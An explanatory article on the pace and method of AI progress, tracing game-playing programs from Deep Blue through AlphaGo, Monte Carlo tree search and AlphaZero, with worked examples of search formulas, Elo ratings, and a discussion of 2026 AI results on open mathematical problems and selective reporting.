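# The pace and method of AI progress in board games, programming and mathematics

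## Which systems are in question, and what could they show about pace and method?

Between 2016 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) programs overtook the best human players of the board game Go, won programming contests, found faster ways to multiply matrices and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Accounts of this progress usually start with AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's research company DeepMind. The progress now extends to research mathematics, where AI models settled several well-known open problems in 2026.

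People use AI's record in board games, programming and mathematics to argue about the pace and method of progress. The questions about pace are how quickly AI goes from weak to strong and whether anyone expected it. The questions about method are whether the gains came from more computing power or from better ideas, and which ideas. The record is useful for these arguments because its results are easy to date and hard to dispute. A game has a winner, a program passes or fails its tests, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Most human work has no such test, so it is unclear how far the record applies to it.

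### The systems in order

| Date | System | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Learned Go without human games and beat the AlphaGo of 2016 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm |
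| November 2019 | MuZero (DeepMind) | Matched AlphaZero without having the rules, and played Atari video games too |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode (DeepMind) | Solved contest programming problems at about the level of a middling entrant |
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor (DeepMind) | Found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof (DeepMind) | Reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, together with a geometry program |
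| From September 2024 | Reasoning language models (OpenAI's o1, Google's Deep Think and others) | Write out long working before they answer; Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve (DeepMind) | Rewrites computer code in search of better algorithms |
| 2026 | The models behind the 2026 proofs (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Settled well-known open problems in mathematics |

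The last row covers several models, some of them unreleased. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude, on 19 July, and OpenAI released results on ten further problems on 1 August. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, treats this event as a dividing line for the subject.

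DeepMind's chief executive sees many of the systems in this table as part of one lineage. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture and likens AlphaEvolve's search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for a move. He is describing his own company's work. His account fits AlphaProof well but fits the reasoning models less well, because they grew out of programs that learn from text.

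### How learning and search work together

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little to bring the outputs closer to what the designers want. In a Go program, the input is a board position. A policy network gives each possible next move a probability of being worth trying, and a value network estimates how likely the position is to lead to a win.

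Designers can train a program to imitate human examples, as DeepMind did at first with AlphaGo. They can also use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. In a board game the reward comes only at the end, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the training method has to determine which of the program's many moves contributed to the result. Self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions, supplies as many games as the computers can run.

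Search means examining many possible continuations before choosing one. Noughts and crosses is enough to show how search and a learned evaluation improve each other. In this position X is to move, and the digits mark the empty squares.

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

If X takes square 4, X threatens to complete both the left column and the middle row. O can block only one of them, so X wins. (Square 7 wins in much the same way.)

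Suppose a program starts without this information. For every position it stores an estimate of X's chances, which is 1 if X has won, 0 if X has lost, and 0.5 if the game is drawn or unfinished. Searching one move ahead is useless, because the five positions it compares all have an estimate of 0.5. Searching three moves ahead covers 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences and shows that after taking square 4, X can win whatever O does. The position after square 4 is therefore worth 1, not the 0.5 the program had stored.

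As the program learns, it moves the stored estimate halfway towards the search's answer each time the position comes up, from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, then to about 0.94. After that, a search one move deep is enough to pick a winning square. Two moves earlier, X is in the corner, O is beside it, and it is X's turn. From there, the program needs a search five moves deep to find the forced win without learned estimates, but only three moves deep with them, because the third move reaches the position now rated 0.94. A policy also learns from the same experience. Once the search has chosen square 4 a few times, training raises that square's probability, and later searches try it first.

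A table of estimates is enough for noughts and crosses, but Go has about 10^170 positions, so a program needs a neural network that can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones it has never seen. It also cannot try every sequence of moves, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves step by step and spends most effort on the branches that look best so far, guided by the policy and value estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which repeats a loop of search and training on a large scale. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those the search returned, and its value estimate closer to the final result of the game. The policy improves each round because the policy plus a search plays better than the policy alone,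 so its games make good training material for the next policy. Jones (2021) puts this fact at the centre of the method in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

The rules of a board game determine who won, but programming and mathematics need a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is right. For a contest program, the verifier is a test suite. For a proof, it can be Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step.

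A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It is often trained further, with methods such as reinforcement learning, to reason and act. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation on hard questions.

Training compute is the calculation that goes into building a system, and test-time compute is the calculation the system does on each problem afterwards. One can partly replace the other. Jones trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and then varied how much they searched during play. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about fifteen times less test-time compute at the same strength, until there was no search left to remove. Two equally strong systems may therefore have divided their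 compute quite differently between training and test time, so a comparison that counts only training can mislead.

### Measuring strength

For two-player games the usual scale is the Elo rating, on which the gap between two players gives their expected score. The Irish Chess Union (ICU), in its *Basic Rating Formulae*, sets out the standard version. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

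expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent scores. An expected score of 0.64 does not fix the mix of results. Over a hundred games it could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

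Ratings are meaningful only as differences between players on the same scale. The rating regulations of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), call the scale arbitrary, and a Go rating of 3,700 is not comparable to a chess rating of 3,700. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress ratings at the top of chess, so the same advance in skill may add fewer points there than in Go. The rating formula also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, an assumption that Jones notes fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. When one side wins every game, as AlphaGo Zero did in a hundred games against the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the match alone cannot determine the rating difference, because the formula would make it infinite. FIDE's tables assign a notional 800-point difference in such cases. Researchers need opponents of intermediate strength to rate a very strong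 program properly.

### Four meanings of pace

"How fast did it happen?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ.

- It can mean the time from amateur play to the level of the best humans. This is calendar time for a whole field, and it is easy to confuse with the training time of one program. AlphaZero went from random moves to outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program, in four hours, but those were hours on thousands of specialised chips, after decades of research into computer chess.
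- It can mean the time from the best human level to clear superiority. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point, 3½ to 2½. Three later matches between leading players and chess programs ended level, in 2002 and 2003, and programs won decisively only in 2005 and 2006.
- It can mean the time between successive systems. AlphaZero followed AlphaGo Zero by two months. Intervals like this depend partly on what a laboratory decides to work on and when it publishes, so a long gap need not mean a hard problem.
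- It can mean arrival compared with forecasts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described their win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and Hassabis made much the same remark ten years later. Both statements come from the people who built the program, and neither names the forecasters. A proper test needs predictions that someone wrote down, with dates, beforehand.

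An AI capability can improve gradually over decades and still surprise people when it surpasses human ability. Chess and Go differ on several of these measures, and someone who wants to show that AI progress is sudden, or that it is gradual, can usually find a measure that supports that view.

### Three parts of method

The systems in the table are easier to compare if we ask what each one learns, what it searches, and what checks its answer.

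Experts supplied Deep Blue's knowledge by hand. They chose the features by which the program judged a position, the program relied mainly on search to choose its moves, and the rules of chess settled the result. AlphaZero kept the search and the rules but learned how to judge positions. MuZero also learned an internal model of how the game unfolds and searched within that model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). AlphaTensor turned matrix multiplication into a game for an AlphaZero-style program, in which each move is a multiplication and arithmetic confirms the finished algorithm. In AlphaProof, the moves are proof steps and Lean checks them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) sums up this arrangement as AI exploring and Lean confirming.

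Reasoning language models fit the scheme less well. They do some of their searching in the text they write, where they may try one approach, drop it and start another. Nothing checks the final answer unless someone adds a test suite, proof checker or human referee.

These methods are limited to problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Adamczewski and Bloom point to problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems in mathematics instead require a proof of a general statement. Lean makes automatic checking possible for many of these, provided that someone can first state the problem correctly in Lean.

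Developers rarely change one part of a system at a time, so it is hard to tell which change produced an advance. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind stopped training on human games, merged the policy and value networks, and stopped using fast random playouts to judge positions. Comparing the two programs' ratings cannot show how much each change contributed. To measure that, researchers have to remove the parts one by one and retrain the program each time.

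### What a list of successes leaves out

A table like the one above lists only successes. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) warns that most public evidence on AI in mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions, where "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much human mathematicians helped and how close the solution was to published work. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because the total number of attempts is missing.

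Several groups have tried to count AI systems' failures as well as their successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of one to two percent in a database where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track AI attempts at problems posed by Erdős. In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with $300 to spend on each and no human help, and accepted only proofs that passed Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or two problems, and the other four systems solved none. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, found a far higher success rate with models available in May 2026. It used ten research problems that its contributors had solved without ever posting the solutions. On seven of them, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems.

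Most of the gap between 3% and seven in ten probably comes from the choice of problems. Bloom picked the hardest-looking and most interesting of 652 open problems, while the First Proof problems were all known to have fairly short solutions. The seven-in-ten figure also takes the best result from four systems on each problem. Publicity can exaggerate mathematical ability, but the Lean requirement may have the opposite effect. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that their scores may understate ability because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. The August scores also don't establish what was possible in October, when OpenAI posted its 722 papers.

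Selective reporting distorts estimates of pace, although a checked proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. A laboratory that tries a thousand problems and announces ten solutions looks the same as one that tries ten and solves them all, though the second has a much more reliable system. This is less of a problem in board games. When AlphaZero's developers reported a hundred-game match against Stockfish, they gave the draws as well as the wins, so readers could see the full score.

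## How did programs come to beat the best human players at chess and Go?

Chess programs beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of future positions and scoring them with formulas that people had written. The same design failed in Go. Programs beat the best human Go players only after researchers developed a different kind of search in 2006 and DeepMind combined it with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

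### Chess programs up to Deep Blue

A traditional chess program has two parts. A search runs through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function gives a number to each position where the search stops. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design back to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. The evaluation is usually a weighted sum:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

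Here s is the position, each f measures one feature, such as material (the number and importance of the pieces), the safety of the king or control of the centre, and each c is the weight of that feature. Programmers mostly set the weights by hand. The resulting number is crude because, for example, a count of the pieces still includes a queen that is about to be captured. Looking ahead makes up for much of this, since the search then includes the capture.

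The program assumes that it will pick the move with the highest value and that its opponent will pick the reply with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, visits every sequence of moves down to a chosen depth. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while skipping many of those sequences. In the tree below, the program chooses between two moves, and the numbers are evaluations after the opponent's reply.

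```
           program to move
            /           \
       move A           move B
       /    \           /    \
      3      6         2      ?
```

Move A is worth 3, because the opponent would choose the reply worth 3. The program then examines move B and finds a reply worth 2. B can be worth at most 2, whatever value the question mark represents, so the program stops examining it. The program keeps two bounds as it searches the tree. Alpha is the value it can already secure, and beta is the value its opponent can already hold it to. When alpha equals or exceeds beta, the rest of that branch cannot affect the result.

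If every position has w moves and the program searches d moves deep, minimax evaluates w^d final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates only w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 at best, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million. At best, the program can therefore search about twice as deep with the same effort. This requires it to try the strongest move first in every position. If the program above had started with B, it would have had to evaluate all four final positions. Chess programs therefore search one move deep, then two, then three, and try the best move from each round first in the next. According to Plaat, the first move tried is the best one in more than 90% of the positions that a strong program searches.

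Deep Blue applied this method with special hardware. Its designer, Hsu, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one original goal was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle, a leading program of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 machine had 480 custom chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, roughly the average time for a tournament move. With 35 legal moves in each position, this is enough to look almost seven single moves ahead without pruning, or about thirteen with perfect pruning.

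Deep Blue also had a good deal of chess knowledge. Grandmasters prepared its library of openings, a database covered endings with five or six pieces, and IBM tuned the weights of its evaluation function on master games. Plaat notes that this tuning would justify calling the victory a success for machine learning as well as brute force, although Deep Blue had no neural networks. In February 1996 an earlier version, about half as fast, won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. IBM both doubled the speed and revised the chip before the rematch, so the two results do not isolate the effect of either change.

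### Why the same design failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has around 200 legal moves, according to Plaat, compared with around 35 in chess. Other authors give 250 for Go. Using Plaat's figures, four moves can be played in about 1.5 million different sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Perfect pruning would reduce these to about 2,400 and 80,000, but the gap between the games grows with every further move.

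The number of moves might have been manageable if programs had been able to score Go positions. In chess, counting material gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and their worth depends on which groups will survive and which areas each player will end up controlling. Fights that are still dozens of moves away can decide this. Programs tried to estimate territory directly, but the calculations were much slower than a chess evaluation, so programs had time to examine only a few positions. They used rules of thumb to choose a short list of plausible moves and searched only those, and the list too often left out a good move.

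GNU Go, a well-known program of this type, played at about 10 kyu, the level of a middling amateur, years after Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan.

### What Monte Carlo tree search added

A program can score a Go position using only the rules of the game. It plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this many times. If Black wins 60% of the random games from one position and 45% from another, the first is probably better for Black. The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried these random games, or playouts, on a small 9 × 9 board in 1993. His program played better than chance but worse than the hand-written programs, and the idea led to little progress for ten years. One weakness is that random players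 seldom find the one reply that refutes a move, so a bad move can look good.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree on top of the playouts. The program repeats four steps as long as it has time:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the tree built so far, picking the move with the highest score at each point.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
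3. Playout: from the new position it plays a quick game to the end.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position along the path.

As the counts build up, the search spends more of its time on strong moves and strong replies, so its averages depend less and less on random play. The score used for selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. The best-known rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in the same year, is

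w/n + C √(ln N / n)

where the program has visited the move n times and won w of those games, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and C sets how much the program explores. Suppose C is 1 and the program has made 13 visits. Move A has won six games out of ten and move B one out of three. A scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11 and B scores 0.33 + 0.92 = 1.26, so the program tries B next, despite its worse record, because three games are weak evidence. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that under this rule the estimates eventually converge on the minimax value.

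Coulom's Crazy Stone and another program, MoGo, succeeded at once. Within a few years the new programs had advanced from the middling amateur level of GNU Go to 2 or 3 dan. Plaat, who had worked on game programs in the older tradition, describes how strange this seemed to researchers taught that a search must not miss a move. A Go program could miss most moves, as long as the average result of its playouts was reliable. Most programs replaced the purely random playouts with slightly better ones, using small patterns of stones from master games. On the full board, however, progress stalled at around 4 or 5 dan amateur.

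### What AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but changed what guided it. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe four learned parts in their 2016 *Nature* paper, and Plaat details how these parts were trained.

| Part | What it learned from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 28 million positions from human games | Proposes moves to the search |
| Policy network improved by self-play | About 1.3 million games against earlier versions | Plays the games that train the value network |
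| Value network | 30 million positions from self-play | Estimates who will win |
| Fast playout policy | Human games | Plays quick games to the end |

The policy network had 13 layers and took three weeks to train. Its input was a board position, along with hand-made features such as how many stones a move would capture. For each position, DeepMind adjusted the network to give more probability to the move the human expert had played. After training, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time in games it had not seen.

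DeepMind then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning for a day. The result of each game served as the reward for every move the copy had made in it. The copy played against a pool of earlier versions so that it wouldn't adapt to a single opponent. After this training, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program based on Monte Carlo tree search, without doing any search. A network trained only by supervised learning, or imitating examples, had won 11%.

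The value network learned to predict the winner of a self-play game from a single position. Positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so a network trained on whole games can memorise the results instead of learning to judge new positions. DeepMind avoided this by training the network on positions that were not closely related. Training took a week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips generally used to train neural networks.

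The fast playout policy was much less accurate than the policy network and matched the expert's move only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with the network's 3 milliseconds. Speed mattered more than accuracy because a playout may need hundreds of moves.

The search used the policy network trained on human games rather than the stronger one trained by self-play. The *Nature* paper's explanation is that human players choose from a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best move. A search benefits from having several candidates to compare. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks it needs more study.

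### How AlphaGo's search chose a move

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo's search followed the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the position and a is a possible move in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average result of the visits the search has made to that move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, as seen by the player whose turn it is. For an untried move it is 0 in the example below.
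- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N(s) is the number of visits to the position, counting the one that added it to the tree.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term favours moves that have worked. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(s,a) grows.

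When the search reached a new position, it combined the value network's estimate of the result, v, with the outcome of a fast playout, z, which is +1 or −1. The *Nature* version averaged the two, (v + z)/2, and used the average to update Q for every move on the path.

Suppose there are three candidate moves, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. (AlphaGo used 5, a high value that makes the search explore widely.) The numbers in the last column are invented.

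| Visit | √N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.22 | **0.42** | 0.14 | B | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.32 | **0.36** | 0.17 | B | −0.3 |
| 4 | 2.00 | **0.40** | 0.10 | 0.20 | A | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.15 | 0.12 | **0.22** | C | +0.5 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.19 | 0.14 | **0.62** | C | +0.5 |

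On the first visit no move has any results yet, so the search tries A, the move the policy network rates highest, and A returns −0.2. On the second visit A's score is −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.22. B's score is now higher, so the search tries B. By the fifth visit A and B have both returned poor results, while C's bonus has been growing with √N(s), so the search tries C and gets a good result, +0.5. If C keeps returning +0.5, the search follows it on every visit up to the seventeenth and then checks A again on the eighteenth. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high average could come from one or two lucky results.

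The search tries a move sooner if the policy network gives it a higher probability, and keeps exploring it if the results are good. This lets the search correct the network's mistakes, but it may take a long time to first try a move with a very low probability.

### Which parts mattered

Silver, Huang and colleagues tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. The version that averaged the value network with playouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. On the Elo scale, a 95% score corresponds to a gap of about 500 points. Even without playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program of the time. Plaat concludes from the comparison that each network contributed significantly and that the networks complemented one another.

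Later work at DeepMind helps explain why two estimates were better than one. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned the program's settings with a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to test next. When the team let the balance between the two estimates change during a game, the best formula relied more on the value network early on, when it was better at judging the whole board, and more on playouts towards the end, when few moves remained and playouts became accurate. As the value network improved from version to version, the tuning gave it increasing weight, and DeepMind eventually dropped playouts.

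More hardware also improved AlphaGo, though less than adding the missing parts did. The single-machine version used 48 processor cores and 8 GPUs. A version spread over many machines used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs and was around 200 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to a score of about 76% against the single-machine version.

### The matches

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London in October 2015. Fan Hui was a 2 dan professional, and Plaat estimates that AlphaGo then played at about 5 dan professional level. Lee Sedol was a 9 dan who had won 18 international titles, so he had reason to be confident before he played AlphaGo in Seoul five months later.

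In two rounds of development before the match, tuning the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. With a formula for dividing up its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each move, and its longest searches came at around move 150. Chen and colleagues also report a large gain from moving to tensor processing units, Google's own chips for neural networks. These gains come from games between versions of AlphaGo and may be different against a human opponent.

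AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016. Its most famous move was move 37 of the second game, a stone on the right-hand side of the board that many players at first thought someone had put there by mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page about the project, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Fan Hui, who examined the program's data after the match, found that AlphaGo had favored a different move and switched to move 37 only after Lee's 36th move. The late switch fits the selection rule. With c at 5, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a score of 0.0005 × √N(s). If the other moves score about 0.1, the search will not try this one until it has visited the position 40,000 times. A position deep in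 the tree may never get that many visits, but every pass of the search starts from the position on the board. AlphaGo played the move because the search and the position estimates outweighed the low probability that the policy network had learned from human games.

Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, which AlphaGo's search handled badly. Google DeepMind puts the chance of that move being played at the same 1 in 10,000. While AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves, this reply lay further down the search tree, where such an improbable move would get few visits or none. That is probably why AlphaGo failed to avoid it. An alpha-beta search would not skip a move within its depth for looking unlikely, because it rules out a reply only when it can prove that the reply doesn't matter.

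An error by the value network then made AlphaGo's situation worse. DeepMind reported during the game that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the network still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. For several moves, the program was therefore choosing between continuations using a wrong evaluation of the position. More search does not reliably correct such an error, because the search averages estimates from the same network. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

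A newer version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Ke was first in the Korean, Chinese and Japanese rankings. DeepMind had prepared with 60 online games against leading professionals around the turn of the year. The version that beat Lee would have needed a head start of about three stones for an even game against Master. Master ran on four tensor processing units, while the earlier version had used 48. Master's training still began with human games, but DeepMind was already working on AlphaGo Zero, which used none.

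## What changed when programs learned without human games, and then without the rules?

AlphaGo learned its first moves from human games and used the rules of Go to search ahead. DeepMind dropped the human games in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, and two years later MuZero searched ahead without being given the rules. Neither change made the programs weaker, and both made the method usable on more problems. The programs still needed millions of practice games. By late 2026, language models could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it for the first time, but they had already learned from huge amounts of human text.

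### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. Its outputs are a probability for each move, written p, and a value v, on AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, start the network with random weights and repeat these steps:

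1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 passes through the tree, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It converts the visit counts into search probabilities, π, and picks its move at random according to them.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. For each position, the program stores π and the result z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 otherwise.
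4. Training adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from recent games.
5. The new network takes over the self-play if it wins 55% of its games against the best earlier one.

The training in step 4 tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. If v was −0.2 and the player won, the error is 1.2² = 1.44. If v had been 0.5, it would have been 0.25.
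- −π·log p measures the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. For each move, it multiplies the search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability. It then adds up the products and reverses the sign.
- c‖θ‖² is a penalty on large weights. θ stands for all the weights in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and c is a small constant. The penalty makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

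The earlier example of a search with three candidate moves shows what the middle part, −π·log p, does. The network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but after 17 visits the search had followed A twice, B twice and C 13 times. This makes the search probabilities about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.76. With natural logarithms, −π·log p is 1.96, of which move C contributes 1.76. The total would fall to its minimum of 0.71 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training raises the probability of C, so the next search will try C before the fifth visit.

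The training loop improves the program because the network plays better with search than without it. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, and the full program had 5,185. Each round of training passes some of that advantage to the network, while the game results keep its value estimates tied to who actually won. This doesn't guarantee steady progress. Earlier research had suggested that self-play programs might cycle without improving or forget what they had learned, but AlphaGo Zero's training went smoothly.

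Anthony, Tian and Barber independently arrived at the same idea, which they called expert iteration, and applied it to Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They call the slow tree search the expert and the fast neural network the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the expert's next search. The paper came out in May 2017, five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

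### How much did dropping human games help?

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it used a twelfth as many chips to play that version a hundred games under the conditions of the Seoul match, and won them all.

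To compare self-play with imitation, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games.

This experiment doesn't settle whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master provides better evidence because it had much the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Human knowledge evidently wasn't necessary, but the match can't show that using it did harm unless the two programs had equal training.

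Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the new training algorithm when they announced the program, but the experiments in Silver and colleagues' paper suggest that the network's design also mattered a great deal. DeepMind trained four networks on the same self-play games. A residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, scored over 600 Elo points higher than the older design. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The total gap between the final AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee was 1,446 points. These gains may not add up in the same way in a full training run, but they are too large for the lack of human games to explain the 100–0 result.

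AlphaGo Zero learned Go partly in the order people do. After three hours of training it greedily captured stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups survive. It rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences, then came to favor previously unknown variations. But it was late to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things people learn.

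### One algorithm for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on Go's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position gives eight equivalent positions, so every game supplied eight times as much training data. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to handle draws, and updated one network continually without the 55% test.

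*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The design suited Go best, because a local pattern of stones works in much the same way anywhere on the board, whereas in chess a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still beat a leading program in each game.

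| Game | Length of training | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result of the main match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on 5,000 tensor processing units generating games at once. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one chip, and the 13 days for Go equal 178 years.

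Plaat considers AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. It was general only in that one training method worked for all three games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi.

### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

The preprint by Silver and colleagues in December 2017 reported that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of a hundred games against Stockfish. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend longer on critical positions. Stockfish ran 64 threads with only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already analysed. It had no library of openings, and DeepMind used the previous year's champion version instead of the newest one.

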